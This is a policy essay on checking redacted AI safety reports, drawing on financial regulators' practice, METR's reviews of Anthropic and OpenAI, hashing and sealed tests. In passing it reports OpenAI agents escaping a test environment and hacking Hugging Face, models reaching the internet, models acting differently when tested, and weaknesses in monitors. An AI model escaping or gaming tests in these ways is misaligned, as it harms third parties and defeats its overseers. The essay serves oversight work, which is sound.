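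Research on listed companies suggests that regulators should look especially hard for bad news in redacted material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, lets companies redact details of important contracts if they are commercially sensitive and immaterial to investors. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Bao, Kim and Su tested whether managers also use these redactions to hide bad news. They used the bets of short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, to estimate how much bad news managers were withholding. Companies with unusually heavy short selling made more redaction requests in the following quarter, and their later profits and share prices tended to be worse. Requests made when short selling was light tended to precede better results. Some redactions therefore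 seem to have protected commercially sensitive information, while others hid bad news.

Short selling is only an indirect sign of what managers know, but trading by company insiders points the same way. A study by Yoon and co-authors, described in Cox Today, found that insiders increased their trading immediately after their company filed a redacted contract, which suggests that the supposedly immaterial text mattered to people who had read it.

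Until April 2019, companies needed the SEC's approval before they redacted a contract. Now they redact first, and the SEC reviews a selection. Its staff ask for a paper copy of the full contract with the redacted parts marked, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. They may also ask the company to justify the redactions, according to the National Law Review. One commissioner, Robert Jackson, objected that companies would "feel more free to redact as they wish". California's SB 53 doesn't require any review of redactions.

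### Checking whether the hidden text is true

Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for auditors of listed US companies, auditors check a company's accounts for items that never existed and for items that the company left out. An official can check the 34 attacks in the same way. The official first finds the log of each attack and confirms the date, the model version, the safeguards in force and the score, then searches the logs for attacks missing from the report. Suppose the developer launched 40 attacks and discarded six as system crashes. If those six had got through, the safeguards blocked 33 of 40 attacks, or 82.5%, instead of 33 of 34, or 97%.

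Logs rarely show why staff made a choice, so the official also interviews the people who designed, ran and scored the test. It helps to interview them separately and to include someone who disagreed with the conclusion. Useful questions include who chose the attacks, which kinds they left out, and what they would have tested with another month. METR learned about the faults in Anthropic's side-task test by asking questions. But auditors can't rely on staff's answers alone, so an official should look for a record that confirms each important answer.

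The official can then rerun some of the tests or ask an independent evaluator to do it. A model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one changed result means little. Suppose the official tries ten new attacks of the same kind and two succeed, a much higher rate than the developer's one success in 34 attacks. If the three successes were distributed at random among all 44 attacks, at least two would fall in the official's ten about 12% of the time. The official therefore has good reason to run more tests but too little evidence to accuse the developer of misreporting.

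The written record should answer each of the three questions separately. A single verdict of "satisfactory" could mean either that the developer was justified in withholding a number or that the number was correct. The record should also list what the official didn't check.

Regulators differ in how much they publish about their reviews of redactions. According to the National Law Review, the SEC reveals only that it has opened and closed a review, and it returns or destroys the documents afterwards. The EPA publishes a spreadsheet with its decision on each case and a short reason. An AI regulator could do the same without revealing any redacted text. It should probably keep its working notes for longer than the SEC keeps the documents, so that later officials can see whether an old problem has returned.

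### How many items to check

Suppose a document has 40 redactions, of which 4 are unjustified, and an official checks 10 chosen at random. The official misses all four only if they all fall among the 30 that nobody checks. The chance is 30 in 40 for the first, then 29 in 39 for the second, and so on:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The official therefore finds at least one unjustified redaction about 70% of the time. With a check of 20, the chance of missing all four is much smaller:

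20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 ≈ 0.05

The larger check succeeds about 95% of the time. A common shortcut treats each item as having an independent 10% chance of being bad, which would give only 65% for the smaller check and 88% for the larger. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a manual for bank examiners, uses a method of this kind for groups of about 100 items or more. For smaller groups, it refers examiners to the agency's economists for help.

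The calculation assumes that the official recognises every unjustified redaction in the sample. An official who recognised only half of them would find at least one in a check of ten about 42% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the developer can't influence the selection. A developer could add 60 harmless redactions, making 100 in all, which would lower the chance of finding an unjustified one to about 35%.

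If a random check of ten of the 40 redactions finds none unjustified, a large number of unjustified redactions is unlikely, but there could still be some. If nine of the 40 were unjustified, the check would miss them all about 5% of the time.

Examiners often choose items by judgement instead. In one of the OCC's examples, a bank has 100 problem loans that it still treats as earning interest. Examiners pick 24, including all four in the two riskiest groups, and find five errors. They may report five errors in 24 loans, but they can't conclude that about a fifth of all 100 are wrong, because they chose loans that were likely to have errors. An official checking an AI document could combine judgement and random sampling by reading every redaction next to an important safety claim and a random sample of the rest.

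An official could read all 40 redactions in an afternoon, so sampling is much more useful for raw records, such as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

### Whether examiners learn more than outsiders

This work is worthwhile only if officials learn something outsiders could not have worked out. Two recent studies of banks use confidential ratings to test whether they do.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) examined Federal Reserve ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 25,245 examinations between 2005 and 2023. The researchers used a model to predict each rating from the company's previous rating, size, capital, securities, loans and profits, adding more detailed accounts and share-price data where available. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They used the difference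 between the actual and predicted ratings to measure what the examiner had added.

One of the model's inputs, a company's previous rating, is secret, although Beyhaghi and colleagues describe the inputs as public in their conference slides. An outsider without that rating would make worse predictions, so the study doesn't show that the public could work out 70–80% of what examiners conclude.

Examiners' ratings differed more from the predicted ratings when examiners had better access to private information. On the 1-to-5 scale, the gap between actual and predicted ratings averaged 0.219, equivalent to a one-grade difference in about one of every five examinations. The average gap was 0.033 smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the company than when it was within 25 miles, or about three fewer one-grade differences per 100 examinations. It was 0.027 smaller for off-site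 examinations than for on-site ones, mainly among companies without publicly traded shares. It was 0.042 smaller for publicly traded companies than for others, and outsiders already know more about publicly traded companies.

These effects are small. The Federal Reserve might also have sent nearby examiners to unusual companies, so the researchers compared examinations of the same company by different examiners. The effect of distance remained, but the effect of off-site work weakened, probably because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations.

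A larger problem is that an examiner who departs from the model may be mistaken. Tomy, an accounting scholar at the University of Chicago who discussed both studies at a conference, notes that these departures mix private information with examiners' judgement, random error and anything the model left out. An erratic examiner would therefore look well informed by this measure. Tomy also criticises the two-step method, which can bias the results. Beyhaghi and colleagues report similar results from a one-step version, but it still doesn't separate private information from error.

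The companies' later results give only limited support to the idea that examiners knew more. When a rating was one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets were 5.9% smaller the next year and its capital was slightly higher relative to its assets, so companies evidently responded to the ratings. When a rating was one grade more lenient than predicted, bad loans were higher by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they had private good news, bad loans should have been lower. The researchers suggest that leniency let risks build up, but the lenient examiners may simply have been wrong.

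Some examiners were also persistently harsher than others. If an examiner had rated other companies one grade more harshly than predicted, the next company's rating would be about a quarter of a grade harsher on average.

### Whether ratings predict bank failures

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, compared ratings with bank failures. Their data cover more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of those banks failed. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within three years, though there were exceptions such as Silicon Valley Bank. About 6% of banks rated 4 failed within three years, as did 30% of those rated 5.

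The researchers then compared the ratings with figures from public accounts on profits, reliance on expensive deposits, and growth in lending. Each score in the table is the chance that a model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that failed than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The models used only data available before the period they were predicting.

| When the bank failed | Confidential ratings | Public accounts | Both |
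|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Examiners' ratings predicted bank failures slightly better than public accounts did in the last year before failure, but clearly worse further ahead. Adding ratings to the accounts improved the predictions a little over every period, so examiners apparently knew things that the accounts didn't show. But they were slow to react to rapid lending growth, a well-known danger. The banks whose lending grew fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks.

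Tomy calls predicting failure one year ahead "a low bar", because simple accounting ratios have predicted bankruptcies over short periods since the 1960s. A supervisor might also wait to give a 5 until outsiders can see that the bank will fail. Regulators also usually decide when a failing bank closes. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing banks. A rating of 5 is therefore partly a prediction of what the regulators themselves will do.

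The comparison may also be unfair to examiners because they help make the public accounts accurate. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure lowered their reported capital 30% of the time, compared with 7% for all banks. A simpler model based on accounts did almost as well when Correia and colleagues left out these revisions, but without examiners, banks might have filed less honest accounts in the first place.

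The best evidence that examination changes what banks report comes from a natural experiment. Many smaller banks alternate between state and federal examiners, and the federal ones tend to be stricter. Banks that happened to be due for a federal examination early in the 2008 financial crisis went on to admit larger losses and pay smaller dividends than similar banks. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%, though their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. Strictness also had a drawback, since these banks lent less. As Tomy points out, the experiment compares stricter supervision with more lenient supervision, not with none. It is also weak evidence about the largest banks, which don't follow the alternating schedule.

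### What carries over to AI

An examiner of AI developers might add more to what is already public than a bank examiner does. In the study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, on-site work made the most difference at companies without publicly traded shares, where outsiders had less information. Outsiders know even less about a developer's internal models. An AI regulator could read many of the logs remotely, but it would probably still need staff on site to talk with the people who can explain them.

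Bank examiners often make a bank correct its published accounts without revealing what is in their own reports, and this should also work for AI. An official who found six discarded attacks could require the developer to change its published claim from "highly reliable" to something the evidence supports. The public would benefit even if the numbers stayed hidden.

Examiners would probably differ more in AI, where they have less agreed guidance to follow. A regulator could measure these differences by having two teams grade the same file separately, but it would be harder to tell which team was right. Banks report capital and profits under common definitions every quarter, so researchers can compare thousands of them. But two AI developers that each report blocking 97% of attacks may have tested against attacks of very different difficulty. A regulator could require every developer to run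 some of the same tests, but developers might then train their models to pass them.

The bank studies also depended on hundreds of failures. Even with that experience, examiners were worst at spotting dangers several years ahead, before losses appeared, and an AI supervisor would mostly be looking for dangers like these. Smaller failures could partly substitute for a record of catastrophes. Officials could write down which filters or monitors they expect to fail within six months, then compare their predictions with what happens. This would test whether they understand a developer's controls, but not whether they can foresee a catastrophe.

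An accurate test result in the redacted material may still not show how dangerous a model is, because the test may not measure the danger it was meant to. A model might behave better because it detects that it is being tested, or fail a task because the testers gave it poor tools. Rerunning the test would repeat the mistake. The official could confirm from the logs that the safeguards blocked 33 of 34 attacks and still not know whether they would stop a skilled attacker who had a month to prepare.

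## Independent reviewers and technical proofs as additional checks

An official may be able to trace every number in a safety report back to the logs but not know how to design a better test. A regulator that lacks this expertise can hire experts or make the company under review pay for them. For more than twenty years, British financial regulators have had the power to make companies pay.

### Reviews that British regulators order

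Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority to require a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy firm, law firm or consultancy. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Neither agency has to prove wrongdoing before requiring a report.

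If the FCA doubts that a bank's software catches money laundering, it can send the bank a notice with its questions and a deadline. The bank normally proposes a reviewer, often from a panel that the regulators have vetted, then hires and pays them. The FCA must approve the choice. It can also appoint the reviewer itself and charge the bank.

The contract must release the reviewer from any duty to keep the bank's secrets from the FCA and let the reviewer report serious problems immediately, before the final report. The bank and its contractors must give the reviewer reasonable help, and a court can order them to, but the bank may withhold its lawyers' advice. The bank usually sees a draft and can correct errors before the final version goes to the FCA.

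The public hardly ever sees the report. Disclosing confidential information from it without consent is a crime, with some exceptions for official purposes. The regulators publish little more than the number of reviews, their broad subjects and their cost. A report on how Royal Bank of Scotland treated struggling small businesses first became public through a leak.

A reviewer paid by the bank has a reason to please it. The need for the regulator's approval works against this, because the regulator may reject a firm that has written lenient reports in the past. That threat matters less to a large consultancy that earns far more from advising banks than from reviewing them.

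An AI regulator could use the same power when its own checks reach their limit. After confirming that a developer's safeguards blocked 33 of 34 attacks, it could order the developer to pay specialists to attack the safeguards for a month. The three American state laws give officials no such power, and the developer will hire the auditor under Illinois's audit rule.

### What METR told the public about Anthropic's redactions

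Outside reviews of AI developers have so far taken place without a regulator's order, but the reviewers have published their conclusions. Reviewers began commenting on redactions in a 2025 trial. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from a report on Claude Opus 4 because it thought they would help people misuse AI or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR (2025) read the full report and a draft of the company's internal review, and interviewed key employees.

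METR judged the redactions in that report, and later those in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, by four criteria. It describes the general nature and extent of what is missing, says whether it accepts the company's stated reasons, weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and says whether any redaction is material to its own disagreements with the report.

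The last criterion is probably the most useful to outsiders, because it shows whether the argument depends on text they can't see. The argument about Opus 4.6 mostly didn't. Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to another public document, five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. Anyone could have found this, but only by closely comparing two long documents.

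Other points did depend on private access. METR had worried about training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan for this problem had failed to run on 4% of the exercises, and that staff had done a basic check of whether those exercises looked more worrying than the rest. METR published this and downgraded its objection. In another case, METR dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the new model was more willing to help with safety research. Readers know that METR accepted the explanation, but not what it was.

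METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic examined METR's review before publication. METR reworded one point to reveal less about changes in training, and said that none of its major conclusions relied on the lost detail. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none appeared. METR wants Anthropic to be able only to redact future reviews, not block them.

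The review also led Anthropic to revise its report. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February 2026 and received the revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, listed them in an appendix, and published both versions of its review. Readers can therefore see which criticisms led to changes, whereas they rarely can when a bank corrects its accounts after an examination.

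A reviewer that returns to the same company can also use what it learned before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic report, drew on the five redacted passages and the private answers from METR's earlier work.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer who reads a full document learns little about systems that the document describes badly or leaves out. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to employees'. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two such assessments and proposes rules for later ones.

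In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The two organisations had arranged a single visit, with only tentative plans for another. METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness.

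In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

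OpenAI chose the period and the seven questions for the review. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked only about events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for repair. The evaluators could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

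The original plan was two days on site. After METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and then noted in a second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied broader data. This is good evidence that a reviewer's complaints can improve its access, at least when the company wants to cooperate. Still, Charnock and colleagues note that the team could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

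The table compares these two visits with a British review and with the arrangement that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| | British skilled-person review | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Recommended embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The regulator | The company and METR, by agreement | OpenAI | Terms agreed in advance, covering at least monitoring, security controls and alignment |
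| Length | As long as the questions need, up to a deadline | Three weeks | Six days on site | Continuous |
| Access | Whatever help the reviewer reasonably needs | Part of the monitoring system | Transcripts, messages and staff | Equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator and the firm | Anthropic, then the public | OpenAI, then the public | The developer, then the public at least every quarter |
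| Legal power to compel it | Yes | No | No | No |

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. For example, METR's private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. On the first page of the public version, METR states that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

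### Rules for redacting a reviewer's findings

Charnock and colleagues want narrower redaction rights than OpenAI had. The developer would see each report before publication and have a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. It could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

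They compare these limits with ones proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it made the company look bad.

Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 12 of 60 test attacks, and that all 12 used the same trick. Under either set of limits, the developer could have the trick removed from the report, at least until it had repaired the monitor, but it should not be able to remove the numbers. It might argue that the numbers are commercially sensitive because customers would leave if they saw them. Almost any bad finding could cost a company money, so the developer could make this argument about almost any of them. The ban on hiding unfavourable findings will work only if the evaluator,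 not the developer, decides whether a finding is commercially sensitive or just unfavourable.

The statement on materiality is a useful fallback when the evaluator and the developer disagree. If the developer insisted on removing the numbers, the evaluator could publish the conclusion that the monitor was unreliable and add that the missing text was material to that conclusion. Readers would at least know not to treat the redaction as routine. But the statement can't make up for unmarked omissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four developers, omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

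A developer may also want a clause that lets it block publication. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part, and suggest that the public should still learn the purpose and dates of the visit even when a report is blocked. But they conclude that developers should guarantee that they won't block findings. This guarantee seems essential, because a company with a veto would use it on the most damaging reports, and the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is.

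Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to a trusted reviewer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule for such cases in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their evidence if they safely could, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel, which could challenge the need for secrecy. If the panel couldn't see the evidence either, authors could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

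A regulator could adopt the same rule for safety reports. A developer that refused to show anyone the logs of its 34 attacks could not cite those attacks as a reason for release. This would give developers a reason to allow a review without requiring one, but it might be unfair to a company that is legally barred from sharing the evidence.

### Independence without legal power

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession that, however long Anthropic's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would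 publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar commitment.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. This free use went towards the investigation itself, so it is a weaker incentive than a fee. But METR still depends on companies for access, because it can't do this kind of work without an invitation.

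METR acknowledges in a footnote to its OpenAI report that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Readers can trust METR more for disclosing this, but should still assume that the wording is gentler than it might have been.

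Commercial evaluators can have business conflicts of interest. Anthropic also lists the consultancy Accenture, which announced a partnership in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude. Accenture may well assess Anthropic honestly, but it has a business interest in Claude's reputation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose such ties and avoid significant ones. They also suggest moving staff between companies and restricting evaluators from taking jobs at a developer they have assessed or at its competitors. Because so few people are qualified, strict versions of these rules could leave no one to do the evaluations.

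A voluntary system can miss the most serious problems, because a developer can decline to take part, choose a convenient time, or define the scope to exclude them. Volunteering also carries a legal risk, since a court may order an evaluator to hand over what it has learned. In 2020, for example, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that such risks could put off well-intentioned developers and leave the rest unexamined.

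Evaluators also cannot make a company act. Charnock and colleagues propose that they report to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the response is poor. They would eventually like the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body, but think this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), the legal rules are still proposals and Anthropic's own steps are voluntary.

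A law could combine the better parts of both systems. The regulator would order the review, approve the evaluator and set the questions, as the FCA does, and the evaluator would publish its conclusions under narrow redaction rules. The developer could still pay the evaluator, provided it could not end the contract over findings it disliked. The evaluator would then depend less on the developer's goodwill but more on the regulator's, so it might hesitate to criticise an official who had ignored an earlier warning.

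### A fingerprint of the full document

The regulator and the evaluator both need to know that the text they read is the text the developer redacted. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, can help show this. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whether the file is one page or a thousand. Changing a single digit in the file changes the whole string unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

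For example, a developer's public report might say that its "safeguards blocked [redacted]% of attacks in [redacted] tests". On the day of publication, the developer calculates the hash of the full copy, which contains the numbers 97 and 34, and prints it in the public version. A year later, an official asks for the full copy and calculates its hash with the same program. If the two hashes match, this is the file that the developer hashed. If somebody has since changed 97 to 99, they won't match.

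A plain hash could reveal the secret. If those two numbers were the only gaps, an outsider could try every percentage from 0 to 100 with every number of tests from 1 to 10,000. An ordinary computer could hash all of these versions, about a million, in less than an hour, and one would match the published string. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random key to the file before hashing it and giving the key only to the official, along with the full copy.

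The developer could also hash each redacted passage separately, with its own key. After repairing a weakness, it could release the passage describing it and the key for that passage, and anyone could check that the text had not changed since it was hashed. The other passages would stay secret. This would suit a law that allowed redactions only for a limited time.

Hashes would also show which draft each reader had seen. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March. If Anthropic had published a hash of each, METR and a regulator could each have stated which version they had read without revealing its contents. However, saving the same text as a new PDF will usually change the hash.

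A hash can verify that a document is unchanged even if the document is false. If the developer had left six successful attacks out of the report by classifying them as system crashes, the hash would prove only that the figures of 97% and 34 had not changed since the report was hashed. For the official to catch the omission, the developer would have to hash its list of 40 planned attacks before running them. The official could then ask what had happened to the other six. Even that list would not reveal an earlier, unrecorded practice run.

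### A sealed test

A secure computing environment lets two parties run a program on secret data that neither has to show the other. The usual kind relies on a processor that encrypts part of its memory, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. A regulator could use one to try 500 new attacks on a developer's model:

1. The regulator writes a program that will run the attacks and count how many the safeguards block. The developer inspects the program, but not the attacks, to make sure that it will release only the total.
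2. Both sides record the program's hash.
3. The processor loads the program into protected memory and issues a signed statement of the hash of what it has loaded. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own.
4. The developer sends in the model and its safeguards in encrypted form, and the regulator sends in the attacks.
5. The program runs, releases the total, and erases everything else.

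If the total is 470, the regulator learns that 30 attacks got through without receiving a copy of the model that somebody could steal. The developer doesn't see the attacks, so it can't train the model to resist those specific ones. An ordinary test usually reveals either the model to the regulator or the attacks to the developer.

The two sides also need to limit how many questions the program will answer. A regulator could ask for the number of failures in a set of customer conversations, ask again with one customer's conversations left out, and compare the answers to learn whether that customer's conversations included a failure. The seal may also fail. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted signing keys from current processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer running the test in its own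 data centre would have. The regulator would do better to use a machine in a building that neither side controls.

Even a perfect seal proves only that the agreed program ran on the data it received. The developer might load a more cautious model than the one its customers use. The official could compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model in the live service, but somebody would have to take the second hash from the right machines. The 500 attacks might also be poor imitations of what a skilled attacker would try.

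Missing records are even harder to detect. When Anthropic first searched its transcripts for models that had reached the internet, it overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. A sealed program searching the same incomplete collection would have reported three incidents, with a valid signature. An evaluator inside the company could ask the engineers where else they store transcripts.

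## How confidential material leaks, and where it can be kept instead

Anyone who checks a developer's claims has to see material that others could use to do harm. Hackers have stolen such material from regulators, and it has also got out through regulators' own employees and reached journalists and politicians. Investigators can usually work out what outsiders could have read, but they can seldom show that a leak caused damage, partly because thieves have no reason to reveal what they did with the material.

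### Hackers in the OCC's email

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) about strange activity in the agency's email system. Somebody was using an account with administrator privileges to open staff mailboxes. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account, according to its April letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

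Hackers began reading emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, in May 2023. They had access to about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, including those of senior deputy comptrollers (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The OCC did not notice the intrusion for 21 months, until a supplier found it. When the OCC announced that it had notified Congress, its acting head admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025).

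Some of the emails concerned the financial condition of particular banks. In a draft letter to Congress, the OCC's chief information officer predicted "demonstrable harm to public confidence". But the agency had not identified the hackers and did not describe a loss at any bank. In mid-April it was still reviewing the messages and checking whether any had appeared on the dark web.

No bank run followed, but this is weak evidence against the OCC's argument that secrecy prevents runs, because depositors never saw the emails. The more likely harm, an attack using information from the emails, would be hard to trace. A hacker could exploit an unrepaired weakness in a bank's payment system a year after reading about it in an email, and the bank might never learn how the hacker knew. According to Finextra, banks feared targeted attacks and extortion.

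Deleting old emails sooner would have reduced what the hackers found on their first day, but it would have helped only a little because they stayed for 21 months and could read new messages as they arrived. Keeping the most sensitive details out of email would have been safer.

### Hackers in a database of chemical plants

In January 2024, hackers used a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software to break into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a database run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that software.

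High-risk chemical plants had used the database to file lists of their chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses, and security plans describing their fences, locks and alarms. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that the intruder installed a malicious program on the Ivanti device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond that device or took any data, and all the files were encrypted.

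The Department of Homeland Security was less reassuring in a notice to Congress, which Senator Chuck Grassley later attached to a letter of complaint (Grassley, 2025). The department conceded that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the old system gave investigators little visibility. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment as the files, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen the keys. The database also held personal details of 506,191 people the government had screened for links to terrorism. CISA had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the plants to warn them.

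The intruder could therefore have stolen the plants' secrets, but nobody has shown that this happened or that any plant was harmed. A lack of evidence is less reassuring when the system keeps poor logs. An AI regulator would need to record every time someone opened a file, so that after a break-in it could tell developers which secrets were still safe.

Deleting files would have worked much better here than at the OCC. Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, so CISA could no longer use the files to regulate the plants, but it still held them when hackers broke in six months later. CISA may have wanted to keep the files in case Congress revived the programme, but it could have moved them to offline storage.

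### Employees who pass on documents

Rohit Bansal, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York since 2007, left in 2014 and soon joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He obtained about 35 confidential documents from a former colleague at the New York Fed, according to Courthouse News. He also began working for a Goldman client he had examined months before, which broke a rule for former examiners.

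The Federal Reserve (2016) found that Goldman's staff used confidential supervisory information in presentations to clients and prospective clients to win business. An administrative judge later examined two disclosures by Bansal's superior, Joseph Jiampietro, one of which involved a bank's secret CAMELS rating. Jiampietro argued that the secrecy rules covered only information that people received through official channels. The judge rejected this argument in the Federal Reserve's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), comparing it to letting anyone use papers that an examiner had left in a coffee shop.

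New York State fined Goldman $50 million and required it to stay out of some consulting work for three years (Fox Business, *Goldman Sachs To Pay $50 Million Fine To NY Regulator*, 2015). The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million. Bansal and his source, Jason Gross, pleaded guilty only to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life. Jiampietro accepted a lifetime ban more than seven years after the disclosures (Federal Reserve, 2022).

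This case comes closest to showing damage. Goldman used the information for commercial gain, and the judge found that Jiampietro's misconduct caused a loss to Goldman itself. The official announcements don't show whether the banks whose secrets Goldman used lost anything.

An AI regulator would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak. It would recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom would later work for a developer. A former official who remembered how a rival's monitoring system worked could reveal it without taking a document. Encryption would not prevent this, because the official would have been entitled to read the file. The regulator could only limit how many people see each developer's secrets, check which files they open, and keep former officials off competing projects for a time.

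US financial regulators have been slow to adopt such limits. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, the securities industry group SIFMA (2025) and three other trade associations cited an inspector general's review of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The review found that the bureau did not properly restrict which employees could open confidential supervisory information (CSI) and had no defined process for telling firms about a breach. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information* that an inspector general concluded Federal Reserve officials had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries". Although that case involved economic information rather than examination files, it suggests that even a central bank with long experience of secrecy struggles to control its staff.

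### Journalists and politicians

After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in April 2013, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) modelled what a larger attack might do. In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported their conclusion that saboteurs could black out most of the country by disabling nine of its roughly 55,000 high-voltage substations on a hot day. The newspaper had learned of the analysis from people familiar with it and did not name the nine substations.

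A month later, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that at least one FERC presentation on the subject should have been classified from the start, and that officials might have shared it in uncontrolled settings. The leak made the general conclusion public, but the list of targets apparently stayed within official and industry circles. No known attack made use of the leak. It also didn't prompt FERC's new rules on protecting substations, which FERC had ordered five days before the article appeared.

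In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ordered a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland dealt with struggling small businesses, and the reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published summaries but argued that the law prevented it from releasing the full report without consent. A copy leaked to the BBC in 2017. In February 2018, with the text already circulating, a House of Commons committee published it in full.

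The full report embarrassed the bank and the regulator, but it described conduct that was at least four years old and gave attackers nothing to use. RBS had already set up a compensation scheme in 2016, so the leak did not cause that cost. Thousands of business owners with a grievance were among those who wanted the report published, and it was opposed by the people who had the most to lose from criticism.

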